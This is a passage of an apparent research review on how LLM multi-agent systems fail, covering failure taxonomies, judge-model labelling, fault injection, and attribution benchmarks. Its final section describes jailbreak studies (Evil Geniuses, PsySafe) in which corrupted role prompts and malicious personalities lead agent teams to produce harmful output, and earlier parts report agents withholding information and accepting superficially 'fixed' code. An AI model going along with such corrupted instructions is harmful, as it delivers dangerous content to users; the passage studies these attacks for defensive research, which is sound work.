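Step repetition and reasoning-action mismatch are the two most common failures in both versions. Failure to ask for clarification was third in the earlier version, but its share fell by almost five percentage points in the later one, and unawareness of termination conditions rose to third. The April paper also includes an older chart that shows the verification category at 31.4%, ten percentage points above the figure given elsewhere in that paper. The mix of systems and tasks also changed between versions, and three systems supply most of the October traces, so the shares are best read as describing one collection of traces, not as rates to expect in a new system.

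### Two traces

One ChatDev task was to build a standard version of Wordle, the game in which players guess a five-letter word that changes daily. ChatDev produced a program that drew its words from a short fixed list. Cemri and colleagues suspected that the request was too vague, so they rewrote it to rule out a fixed word bank and require a new random word each day. The second program still used a fixed list and also had new errors, such as accepting invalid input. In MAST, this failure is labeled 1.1, disobey task specification.

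ChatDev's reviews could easily miss this fault, as they could with the Tic-Tac-Toe game, because a Wordle game with a handful of words has all its methods and runs without crashing. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the fault comes from how ChatDev is built to interpret requests. The clearer prompt makes vagueness an unlikely explanation, but the base model could still be the cause, and they do not report what GPT-4o writes when it gets the same request on its own. The request is also harder than it looks, because a program with no word list needs some other source of words, such as an online dictionary.

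The other trace comes from AppWorld. The supervisor gave the phone agent a password and told it to log in to the phone app with an email address as the username. The phone agent read the app's documentation, which described the username as the account's phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and the login failed. It told the supervisor that the credentials were wrong and asked for the correct ones, without mentioning that the username had to be a phone number. The supervisor did not ask what was wrong, and the task failed after repeated failed logins.

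Cemri and colleagues use this trace to illustrate mode 2.4, information withholding, but other labels fit almost as well. The phone agent read one thing and did another, which resembles 2.6, and the supervisor went ahead without asking for details, which is 2.2. MAST allows several labels on one trace, but the overlap makes it hard to count causes. The annotators noted that missing information can have at least four sources: an agent that withholds it, an agent that ignores it, a very long context, or a library that mishandles the history. Some pairs of modes with similar symptoms quite often appear together in the labels, with correlations of up to 0.63.

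### Repairing ChatDev

If poor design causes many of these failures, better design should prevent some of them without changing the base model. Cemri and colleagues tested this with ChatDev on 32 small programming tasks, such as a chess game for the terminal, keeping GPT-4o and the wording of the requests fixed. The original system completed 25.0% of the tasks. Rewriting the role prompts to give the chief executive agent the last word raised this to 34.4%, and a larger change raised it to 40.6%.

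The paper describes the larger change in two ways. The main text presents it as an additional check of the program against the high-level goal of the task. The appendix presents it as a new topology, in which the chain of phases becomes a loop that ends only when the chief technology officer agent confirms that the program satisfies every review. Both may accurately describe parts of one repair, but a developer who added only a goal check to the old chain might not get the same result.

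The sample is also small, as the three percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 tasks out of 32. Even in the most favourable case, where the larger repair fixed five failed tasks and broke none, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.06. Elsewhere in the April paper, ChatDev's success rate on this type of task is 33.3%, about as far above the 25.0% baseline as the first repair was. On HumanEval, where ChatDev already solved about 90% of problems, the two repairs added less than two points.

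A parallel experiment with AG2 used mathematics problems from GSM-Plus. Cemri and colleagues replaced the usual arrangement with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and let only the verifier end the run. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 88.8% with GPT-4o as the base model. With GPT-4, it rose from 84.8% to 85.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The repairs therefore support a modest version of the paper's argument, that changing who may end a run and what the agents check can plausibly reduce failures without a change of base model. They do not support the stronger conjecture that many of the taxonomy's failure types will persist with better base models, because nobody ran the original ChatDev with a much better model for comparison. After both repairs, ChatDev still failed on most of the tasks.

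### The judge behind the labels

Cemri and colleagues used a judge model, OpenAI's o1, to label the 1,642 traces because reading them all by hand would have taken far too long. Its prompt included definitions of the failure modes and some worked examples. The shares in the table come from o1's labels. The team released human labels for only 19 traces.

The judge was tested on the five traces from the third round of human labelling. With the examples in its prompt, its accuracy was 94% and its kappa with the human labels was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that the humans had marked (recall), and 83% of the failures it marked matched theirs (precision). Without the examples, kappa fell to 0.58 and recall to 62%.

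The published recall of 0.77 was very probably measured on only 13 failures, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 92%. The test covered five traces and 17 modes, which makes 85 decisions. If the humans marked 13 failures, and the judge found 10 of them and marked 2 others, then accuracy is 80/85, recall 10/13, precision 10/12 and kappa 0.77, all of which match the published values.

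The test also included only 13 failures across 17 modes, or less than one per mode. That is too few to show whether the judge is better at spotting repeated steps, which are easy to see in a log, than withheld information, which a reader notices only by knowing what an agent knew and left out. If it is, the results would overstate step repetition and understate information withholding. The rank order of the common modes may well hold despite this, particularly as it was fairly stable between the two versions, but differences of one or two points between modes or systems mean very little.

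### Failure of the system or failure of the model

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from system design and not only from the limits of the base model, but their definitions do not let a reader of a trace tell which of the two caused a failure. For mode 1.1, they list four possible causes: a flaw in the roles or workflow, a poor request from the user, a model that does not understand the instruction, and a model that understands the instruction but does not follow it. Failures from all four causes get the same label, under a category named after system design.

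The inter-agent misalignment category has a similar problem. Its largest mode, reasoning-action mismatch, makes up about two fifths of the category but can also occur in an agent working alone. Step repetition and disobeying the task also occur in single agents. The modes that most clearly need at least two agents, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together account for under 3% of the October labels. This low share may partly reflect what is visible to the judge, but it is a reason to be cautious about reading MAST as a catalogue of how agents fail to interact.

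The phone agent shows why a trace alone can't settle whether the model or the conversation pattern caused a failure. A more capable base model would probably have used the phone number after reading the documentation. A different conversation pattern might also have prevented the failure. In an AutoGen group chat, every agent would have received the documentation, including the supervisor, who could then have supplied the number. Since either change might have been enough, it makes little sense to blame only the model or only the pattern. An experimenter can only measure how much each change helps, by varying one while holding the other fixed.

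In *MAADBENCH*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) built a team of specialised agents that solves escape-room puzzles by exchanging structured messages, and varied its base model. Each action is a small task with a known answer, such as solving a sum or choosing which puzzle to attempt next, so a program can label every step right or wrong without a human or a judge model. A second program maps the errors to MAST's failure modes. Running the same 200 rooms with five base models, with and without external tools, produced 5,200 traces.

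The workflow was the same in every run, but the number and kind of errors changed with the model. The agents solved 17.1% of the rooms with GPT-4.1 and 48.0% with Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek-R1 always chose a valid next puzzle, but it read the clues correctly only 46.2% of the time when they contained distracting material. GPT-5.4 handled the distractions almost perfectly but chose the wrong puzzle in about a third of cases. A MAST profile therefore depends on the model as well as the system, and it can look quite different with another base model even if the library stays the same. The escape rooms are artificial and the system is not one of the four libraries, so the sizes of these effects don't transfer to ChatDev or AutoGen.

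### Errors in runs that succeed

MAST labels describe what went wrong in a trace, but those errors may not have caused the outcome. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) looked for what they call implicit failures, which are local errors that do not by themselves decide the result. They took 1,048 traces from MAST's dataset, excluding any that lacked a verifiable outcome or that they could not reproduce, and added 780 from two web-research systems. The remaining ChatDev and MetaGPT traces all came from multiple-choice questions in the MMLU test, so they included none of the programming tasks the two libraries were made for.

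At least one such error occurred in 54.3% of the 258 successful traces and in 75.2% of the 1,570 failed ones, so the presence of an error is weak evidence about why a run failed. When an agent recovered, it usually did so without help. Agents corrected or worked around their own mistakes in about 35% of the 3,044 cases, and a manager or planner agent stepped in for another 10%. An agent of equal rank repaired another's error in 1.4%. In one of those cases, in MetaGPT, a reviewer found that the tester's code would crash and sent back a corrected version. The figure is low partly because some systems in the sample, such as AG2's pair of agents for mathematics, have few if any peers that could make repairs.

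These labels also come from a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Huang, Narechania and Sinha audited it more thoroughly than Cemri and colleagues audited o1. Two people checked 45 traces. Both reviewed 73 of the errors Gemini had marked. They both accepted 64 and never both rejected the same one. They also found 21 errors that Gemini had missed, though both people spotted only five of these. Gemini and three other judge models each labelled another 90 traces. Gemini found 90% of the errors on which at least three of the four models agreed, but about 31% of the errors it marked lacked that agreement.

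The audit checked whether the errors were real. To test whether they mattered, the researchers restored each run to the point of an error and continued it from there, once with the original step and once with a correction written by Gemini. They did this for 50 successful and 50 failed runs in each of seven set-ups, and generated new traces with Qwen3.6-27B where they had too few.

| System and task | Failed runs that succeeded after an unchanged replay | After a correction |
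|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| AG2, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| AG2, OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| AG2, GSM-Plus | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The gains in the first four rows are larger than chance would explain, but those in the last three are not. So on multiple-choice questions, repairing errors that supposedly did not decide the outcome helped in a good share of failed runs. However, some of the gain may come from Gemini's own knowledge, because a strong model that rewrites one step of such a run can easily include the right answer.

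The column for unchanged replays is at least as important for anyone who studies these libraries. On GSM-Plus, 42.1% of failed AG2 runs succeeded when the researchers reran them from the middle without changes. Any repair to such a system would appear to rescue many failed runs, and only a comparison with unchanged replays would show that most of those runs needed no repair.

### Naming the agent and the step

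A developer with a failed run usually wants to know which agent to fix and where. MAST labels the trace as a whole, so a judge that assigns its modes perfectly might still be unable to point to the message where the run went wrong. Zhang and colleagues set this harder task in 2025 with a benchmark called Who&When, in which a judge must name the responsible agent and the decisive error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, define the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would turn the failure into a success. In symbols, let Ω be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one:

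```
τ          a failed run, so Ω(τ) = 0
τ(i, t)    the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected
(i*, t*)   the pair with the smallest t for which Ω(τ(i, t)) = 1
```

Under this definition, the supervisor is responsible for the phone app failure. Its opening instruction gave an email address where the app needed a phone number, and this was the first action whose correction would probably have saved the run. The MAST example instead attributes the failure to the phone agent, which withheld what it had read. Both attributions are reasonable. Correcting the supervisor's instruction is a sensible way to change the outcome of this run, but a developer who wants the team to recover from wrong instructions in general would do better to work on the phone agent.

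Who&When contains 184 failed runs. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One. Both systems grew out of AutoGen, and none of the logs comes from CAMEL, ChatDev or MetaGPT. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) reports that all the runs used GPT-4o as the base model. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* also uses 176 runs from TraceElephant, a later benchmark that also records the context each agent had at every step, and these runs come from the same two systems. Findings about which agents cause failures in multi-agent systems are therefore based largely on two systems derived from AutoGen.

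Model judges were at first bad at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues tried giving a model the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time until it saw an error, and repeatedly halving the log. At best, these methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that on the longer Magentic-One logs, one of these methods found the right step in 7.02% of cases, compared with 4.16% for random guessing.

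They also describe a typical mistake by the judge. Magentic-One had to find a figure in a university paper about how much fish a dragon would need to eat. At step 3 an agent searched the web with an inaccurate description. The step looked ordinary, but the wrong results misled the agents for the rest of the run. The judge instead blamed a later step, in which an agent tried to open a file and the log contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

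Ge and colleagues therefore reran the failed task several times instead of relying on a single log. They looked for actions that recurred, assuming that a faulty action is frequent in failed runs and rare in successful ones. Programmers have long used the same idea to locate faulty lines of code. In four repeats of the dragon task, two runs failed again with similar searches and two succeeded with a better one. The method identified the right step in 29.35% of the Who&When runs. It is practical only when the developer can afford to repeat the task and the agents do nothing irreversible.

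Wang and colleagues went back to single logs, but first had a model draw a graph of which steps depend on which, then examined the steps around the most suspicious one in that graph. Across six judge models, they improved step accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. Their procedure gives the judge the correct answer to the task, which developers often don't have, and the judge predicts the effect of a correction instead of running it. They also note that long logs limit the whole approach. With earlier methods, step accuracy averages about 15% on logs of 10 steps and drops to almost zero as logs approach 100 steps.

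### Planted errors and disputed ones

Human annotators are one source of difficulty because they too have to guess which correction would have saved a run. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this guess by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step, inserting a mistake there and letting the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers keep only the runs in which the inserted mistake changes success to failure, so they know the responsible agent and step in advance. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 types of error.

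The benchmark is much larger than Who&When, but only 28% of its text-only runs involve several agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses these 1,750 runs and leaves out the single-agent ones because judges already solve them almost completely. Judges do much worse on Who&When. Single agents may be easier to diagnose, but planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. It reports that surface cues in *Who&When Pro* can let a judge identify the faulty step without following the run. In AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted errors with natural failures, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time matches GPT-4.1 overall. The classifier does better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones, so which of them scores higher depends on the benchmark's mix of planted and natural errors. Planting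 an error makes the cause of a failure certain, but planted errors may not resemble those that agents make by themselves.

Natural failures may also have no single correct answer. TRAIL, a collection of 148 agent traces with human labels, contains 841 errors according to *CatchBench* (2026), or between five and six per trace. When several errors act together, correcting any one of them may not make the run succeed, and then no error meets the definition of decisive. Wang and colleagues deal with this by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most, which requires some measure of how badly a run has failed.

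*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have more than one correct attribution. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 entries in which experts label the faulty steps from more than one perspective, and it also assesses the reasoning behind a judge's choice. In the phone-app run, a judge could get credit for blaming either the supervisor's instruction or the phone agent's incomplete report if it gave a sound reason. Under the Who&When rules, one of those answers would count as an error. Some of the low scores on that benchmark may come from such disagreements, but nobody has measured how many.

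## What one faulty agent does to the rest of the group

*Who&When Pro* plants errors to test judge models, but planted errors can also show how much damage one faulty agent does to its group. Researchers run the same system on the same task with and without a deliberate fault, then compare the results. The fault may be a harmful instruction from an attacker, but much of this research uses ordinary mistakes, such as a bug in an agent's code, a lost message or a false statement.

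### Why researchers plant errors

Labelled traces are weak evidence about what caused a failure, partly because one label can cover several causes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. Claude gave MAST's "incorrect verification" label to 44 runs, in which the failures had begun in five different ways, including wrong decisions, invented facts and garbled handoffs. Another reason is that hard tasks make both agent errors and failed runs more likely, so the two will occur together in the traces even if the errors did no harm. If the experimenter decides which runs get the error, task difficulty can't explain a difference in failure rates between runs with and without it.

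A small program placed between the agents can introduce a fault by deleting, delaying or rewriting a message before the recipient reads it. In normal runs, the same program passes every message on unchanged, so the fault is the only planned difference. The tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) also records the traces of normal and faulty runs in the same format. If it delays a message from a planner to a coder, the trace still lists the message and notes the delay.

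Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, pair each faulty run with a clean one and measure the damage as a fraction:

```
        faulty runs that fail although their clean twin succeeded
loss = -----------------------------------------------------------
        all faulty runs whose clean twin succeeded
```

This fraction probably overstates the damage a little. Many failed AG2 runs succeeded when researchers simply replayed them, so some successful runs would presumably also fail on a second try, even without a fault.

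Fault injection measures how much harm an error does once it occurs, but not how often agents make that error on their own. It therefore complements trace labelling but can't replace it.

### A faulty worker in six systems

Huang and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind, first released in 2024, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made agents faulty in two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's role prompt so that the agent still does its job but makes mistakes that are hard to spot. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages. By default, it rewrites one in five lines or sentences in every message. The rewritten code still runs but gives wrong results. They needed AutoInject because faulty agents were hard to control. Agents told to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines did so in under 2% on average.

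The study tested two systems for each of three structures. In the linear systems, MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, each agent reports only to the next. Self-collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester. In the flat systems, CAMEL and SPP, agents talk both ways and nobody is in charge. SPP uses one model to play several characters. The hierarchical systems were AgentVerse and MAD, a debate between two agents in front of a judge. The tasks were the HumanEval programming problems, 50 trick questions in arithmetic, 100 sentences to translate from Chinese and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers. Each main run had one faulty agent, usually the one carrying out the task, and the scoring was automatic.

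Averaged over tasks, models and both kinds of fault, linear systems lost 23.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, flat ones 10.5 and hierarchical ones 5.5. The paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems, which are the relative losses for each kind of fault with GPT-3.5 alone. The results for individual systems are less consistent. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved with GPT-3.5, with and without AutoInject's default errors.

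| System | Structure | Faulty agent | No fault | With fault | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | Engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | Coder | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| CAMEL | Flat | Assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | Programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | Debater | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | Solver | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |

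MetaGPT, which is linear, and AgentVerse, which is hierarchical, lost the same number of points. Most of the hierarchical advantage here comes from MAD. Self-collaboration and SPP only write code, so on the other three tasks MetaGPT is the only linear system and CAMEL, which has two agents, is the only flat one. Each system also has its own role prompts, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of structure from those of the prompts.

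They came closer to separating them with two four-agent teams, one with a leader and three workers and one in which everyone talked to everyone. On the arithmetic questions, the team with a leader lost 6 or 8 points, depending on the kind of fault, and the other lost 8 or 12. There were only 50 questions, so the teams differed by just one or two answers. When they used Llama-3.1-70B as the base model, hierarchies again lost the least, but whether linear or flat systems lost the most depended on how they introduced the fault.

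Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical advantage to a higher-level agent that receives several versions of the answer from agents doing the same sub-task. This fits MAD well, since the judge can compare the faulty debater's answer with the healthy one's. In AgentVerse, a critic checks a proposed solution, which is harder if it has no other solution to compare. The protection may therefore come more from duplicated work than from having a higher-level agent.

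Having one agent in charge can also be a weakness. MetaGPT's programming score was 22.0 when the researchers made its product manager faulty and 26.8 when they made its engineer faulty, a difference of about eight problems. In AgentVerse, with GPT-3.5 and rewritten role prompts, a team with a faulty solver answered 16% of the arithmetic questions correctly. Adding a faulty critic lowered this to 14%, and adding a faulty planner instead lowered it to 2%, or one question out of 50.

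Some of the checking was superficial. In one example, a system noticed a bug but accepted the same code after someone added a comment saying the bug had been corrected. All six systems could be misled this way. Planted errors occasionally helped. In one CAMEL run, the user agent asked for a planted bug to be fixed, and the assistant also repaired an older one.

Huang and colleagues tried two repairs, both of which add checking. The Challenger adds an instruction to each agent's role prompt to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and rewrites any in which it finds errors. In Self-collaboration, a coder with a rewritten prompt had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The Challenger raised it to 70.7, the Inspector to 74.4 and both together to 75.0. The paper's headline claim that the repairs recover up to 96.4% of the loss comes from the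 combined result. Neither repair did much harm when there was no fault. But the Challenger's prompt states that a malicious agent is taking part, and the Inspector's states that there may be one. A developer who does not suspect a fault would have little reason to write such prompts, and the paper does not test milder wording.

### Lost and damaged messages in AutoGen

Zhou and colleagues corrupted the agents' messages rather than the agents themselves. They built three workflows in AutoGen and ran each on the same 100 tasks, which involved simulated websites, bugs in real software projects and office work in a simulated company. The base models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each combination ran three times, and task-specific programs checked whether each run succeeded. The study's experiments total more than 29,000 runs. The main comparison of structures uses 15,882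 runs in which a planned fault took effect.

In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The "flat" workflow is the same, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor assigns the job to a worker, checks the evidence it sends back, and makes the decision. With faults, the flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%.

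The extra line explains nearly all of this difference, because it carries a copy of the evidence from before the fault. When the worker's message to the next agent disappeared, the flat workflow succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than either of the others. When the fault hit earlier, in the request to the worker or in what the worker observed, the difference was under one point. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment hit the worker's handoff, where the copy helps, so an experiment with more early faults would have produced a much smaller gap. In a follow-up with 18 runs per condition and no added protection, the flat workflow succeeded in every run where the fault hit only the main route and in none where it hit both routes.

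Looking at a source again can make up for lost information, as a second line of communication can. Some of the tasks used the administration pages of an online shop, which an agent can reopen. In each of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with DeepSeek, the experimenters deleted one observation of these pages. The worker later got another table of data in 82 of the runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. No agent went back to the site after the worker had finished browsing and sent its evidence, and in these two workflows every run that lost that message failed.

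Missing content in a message was the hardest fault to notice. Among failures with complete records, 76% of those it caused gave no immediate sign of trouble. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence did not support it. This rule is sensible for work that someone has to audit, but it makes missing evidence look more damaging than it is for a user who only wants the answer.

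Resending messages and removing duplicates fixed lost and repeated messages but did little for wrong content. To fix wrong content, agents had to check the evidence and fetch it again from the source, because another copy of a corrupted message contains the same error.

### Why the rankings differ

Hierarchies ranked first in one experiment and last, alongside chains, in the other, partly because the papers use the same names for different graphs. "Flat" means open discussion in one paper and a chain with a shortcut in the other. MAD's judge receives answers to the same question from two agents, whereas AutoGen's supervisor depends on a single worker. If that worker's message is lost, the supervisor has nothing to check.

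The location of the fault also matters, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an analyst tells a programmer that a Tic-Tac-Toe game must reject illegal moves, and the programmer tells a tester. Each handoff preserves this rule with probability 0.9. The developer can also add an equally reliable direct link from the analyst to the tester.

```
chain only:                0.9 × 0.9                  = 0.81
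chain and direct line:     1 − (1 − 0.81) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.981
```

The tester misses the rule in 19% of runs without the direct line and in about 2% with it. In a longer chain where each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. If p is 0.99, that chance falls below one half after 69 steps. Wang and colleagues call this formula only a baseline, since agents can recover from errors and one error can make the next more likely.

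If every message from the programmer to the tester is deleted, the chain delivers the rule in 0% of runs, while the direct line still delivers it in 90%. The flat AutoGen workflow did well in this same situation.

Suppose instead that the analyst is faulty and tells its colleagues that O may overwrite X. The same numbers now give the chance that this false rule reaches the tester, which the direct line raises from 81% to 98%. In 73% of runs, the tester hears the false rule from both colleagues and may take this as confirmation. A second route from the same source protects against a lost message but makes a faulty source more dangerous. To catch the analyst's mistake, the tester needs a different source, such as the user's original request. Zhou and colleagues did not test a faulty worker, but both of the worker's routes would have carried the same wrong evidence.

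The calculation also optimistically assumes that the tester uses the rule whenever it arrives. Of the 95 failed runs that Claude annotated for Wang and colleagues, 68 contained evidence against the error before the end, but agents acted on it in only seven.

### Facts lost where branches merge

An agent that combines several sources may leave something out. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering, and running computer systems. People wrote 39 of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash drafted the rest, and two of the paper's authors had to approve each one.

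In 232 tasks, the researchers gave a starting agent a unique identifier that stood for a requirement, such as a rule about data storage. A program then searched the later agents' messages for the exact identifier and scored how far it had travelled, with 100% meaning it reached the last layer of agents. In another 226 tasks, they gave one agent a false statement, and a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, decided whether each later response treated the statement as true. The table compares three of the five structures. In "merging" teams, several agents report to one.

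| Base model | Identifier: chain | Identifier: merging | Identifier: everyone connected | False belief: chain | False belief: merging | False belief: everyone connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.9% | 49.4% | 100% | 18.5% | 7.1% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83.9% | 64.4% | 100% | 24.1% | 15.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 100% | 16.7% | 15.5% | 27.1% |
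| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 20.7% | 100% | 55.9% | 25.6% | 49.2% |

Teams that merged messages lost the identifier most often with every model. In one task, an agent labelled a rule about approved software sources a "Critical Security Constraint". A second agent merged that message with one from a third agent and wrote a complete deployment file that left the rule out. The third agent's message had not repeated the rule, so it added competing material but no second copy of the rule.

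However, merging caused only about half of the losses in these teams. Mazumder and colleagues examined all 90 cases in which the identifier did not reach the end. In 47, the merging agent received it in another agent's message and dropped it. In 22, no message to the merging agent contained it, nearly always because the starting agent had never mentioned it. In the remaining 21, a later agent lost it. A search for an exact identifier also misses rules that an agent has paraphrased, but in the two cases that the paper describes in detail, the rule itself was gone.

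The comparison is also weak because the researchers wrote each task for one structure, so the merging teams had different tasks from the chains, possibly harder ones. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same tasks in all three workflows. The perfect scores for fully connected teams are little evidence of skill, since every agent there receives messages directly from the agent that has the identifier.

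Across all structures, agents treated the false statement as true in 17.7% of responses with GPT-4.1 mini, 40.3% with Llama, and just above 20% with each of the other two models. These labels include responses that base a plan on the statement without repeating it, which are hard to judge. Two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 on them, and the published comparisons with human labels cover two judge models other than DeepSeek.

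With all four models, fully connected teams kept every identifier but also adopted more false beliefs than merging teams did. This fits the calculation, since a direct line carries true and false statements equally well. But the differences in false beliefs between structures were statistically significant only for Llama, so this part of the result is tentative.

### When a hierarchy helps

Huang and colleagues end by recommending hierarchical designs in general, citing their popularity in human organisations. Their results support only the narrower claim that, on short tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, teams with a hierarchy lost less performance on average when one of the agents doing the work was faulty, most clearly when a judge had two answers to compare. The benefit also depended on the team's structure and on which agent was faulty. AutoGen's supervisor could not recover any better than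 a chain could when its only worker's message went missing, and a faulty planner did more damage to AgentVerse than a faulty critic.

A developer therefore needs to know which fault is likely before choosing a structure. If messages get lost, a second route helps, as long as it branches off before the point of loss. If a worker may be wrong, a second worker that does the task independently helps more, as long as someone compares the two answers. Two workers with the same base model may still make the same mistake. A faulty leader is harder to guard against because every agent below it works from its instructions. To notice the fault, the other agents would need access to the user's own request.

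This also affects how the results apply to the original MetaGPT, which had a shared message pool instead of the direct messages that Huang and colleagues used. The pool might limit the damage from a requirement lost along the way, but if the product manager wrote the wrong requirement to begin with, the pool would only make it easier for other agents to find that requirement. No experiment described here has tested both faults in the same team, with the same prompts and tasks, while changing only which agents can read which messages.

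## How harmful instructions spread from agent to agent

A harmful instruction travels through the same messages as an ordinary error, but agents are more likely to refuse it. An agent has no reason to refuse a wrong board size for a Tic-Tac-Toe game, but the developer of its base model trained the model to refuse requests for malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets past this training. To spread, a harmful instruction has to jailbreak one agent, and that agent has to repeat it in a form that the next agent also accepts.

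To test whether harmful instructions spread, an experiment has to give the hostile text to one agent and then examine agents that never read it. If every role prompt contains the text, harmful output from the whole group shows only that hostile role prompts work. Most of the numbers in the two early studies of the libraries come from experiments that put the text into every role prompt. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that period.

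### Corrupted roles in CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev

In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) rewrote role prompts so that agents would comply with any request, then sent the systems harmful requests. They scored the results at three levels: the system did not explicitly refuse, it gave a partly harmful answer, or it described the harmful behaviour in full. The table shows the results on their own questions (the percentages are consistent with a set of 72) when the hostile text was in the prompt that describes the whole system.

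| System | Agents | No refusal | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 88.9% | 41.7% | 15.3% |
| CAMEL, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 94.4% | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| MetaGPT, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 98.6% | 47.2% | 31.9% |
| ChatDev, GPT-3.5 | 7 | 98.6% | 51.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4 alone | 1 | 61.1% | 30.6% | 20.8% |
| ChatDev, GPT-4 | 7 | 87.5% | 43.1% | 38.9% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that harmful behaviour increases with the number of agents. But they tested each number of agents in a different library, with its own prompts and kind of output, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the library. Attacks on groups also had ten steps to succeed, while attacks on a single agent had only five. To test the claim, an experimenter would have to add agents within one library and keep everything else the same.

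An experiment that corrupted one ChatDev role at a time came closer to measuring spread. With a corrupted chief product officer, ChatDev failed to refuse 80.6% of the requests and gave a fully harmful answer to 20.8%. The figures were 75.0% and 16.7% for the chief executive, 68.1% and 18.1% for the chief technology officer, and only 6.9% and 1.4% for the programmer. With a corrupted reviewer, ChatDev refused every request.

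The result for the reviewer also serves as a baseline, because the agents that speak before the reviewer had their normal role prompts in that test and evidently turned down every request. Corrupting the product officer brought the share of requests without a refusal to 80.6%, so some of the same agents had probably gone along with requests they would otherwise have rejected. This is evidence that one agent can corrupt others, although the corrupted agent may have written much of the harmful text itself.

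Tian and colleagues attribute the differences between roles to rank, since senior agents direct junior ones, and to ChatDev's fixed order, in which the executives speak early and the reviewer late. The experiment can't separate the effects of rank and order. Corrupting a whole phase produced the same pattern. The agents did not refuse 90.3% of requests when the design phase was corrupt and 73.6% when the coding phase was, but they refused every request when the testing or documentation phase was corrupt.

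### Danger in one agent and danger in all

*PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents malicious personalities and tested CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and AutoGPT on 200 harmless requests, half of them for code, and 659 dangerous ones. It used two agents from AutoGPT, an early program for autonomous agents. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the base model and also labelled each agent's behaviour as safe or dangerous. Its labels were close to those of one human evaluator, who marked slightly more behaviour as dangerous.

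The study introduced two measures:

```
                       tasks in which at least one agent behaves dangerously
process danger rate =  -----------------------------------------------------

all tasks

                       tasks in which every agent behaves dangerously in round r
joint danger rate(r) = ---------------------------------------------------------

all tasks
```

The table gives both rates for the harmless requests, so any danger comes from the attack, not the task. The researchers put the hostile text either in the user's message alone or in both the message and the role prompts.

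| System | Message only: process | Message only: joint, round 1 | Message and roles: process | Message and roles: joint, round 1 | Message and roles: joint, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 94.9% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 40.3% | 28.1% |
| AutoGen | 99.5% | 30.6% | 100.0% | 51.0% | 41.3% |
| MetaGPT | 2.6% | 0.0% | 57.0% | 2.1% | one round only |
| AutoGPT | 94.4% | 60.2% | 94.9% | 66.8% | one round only |

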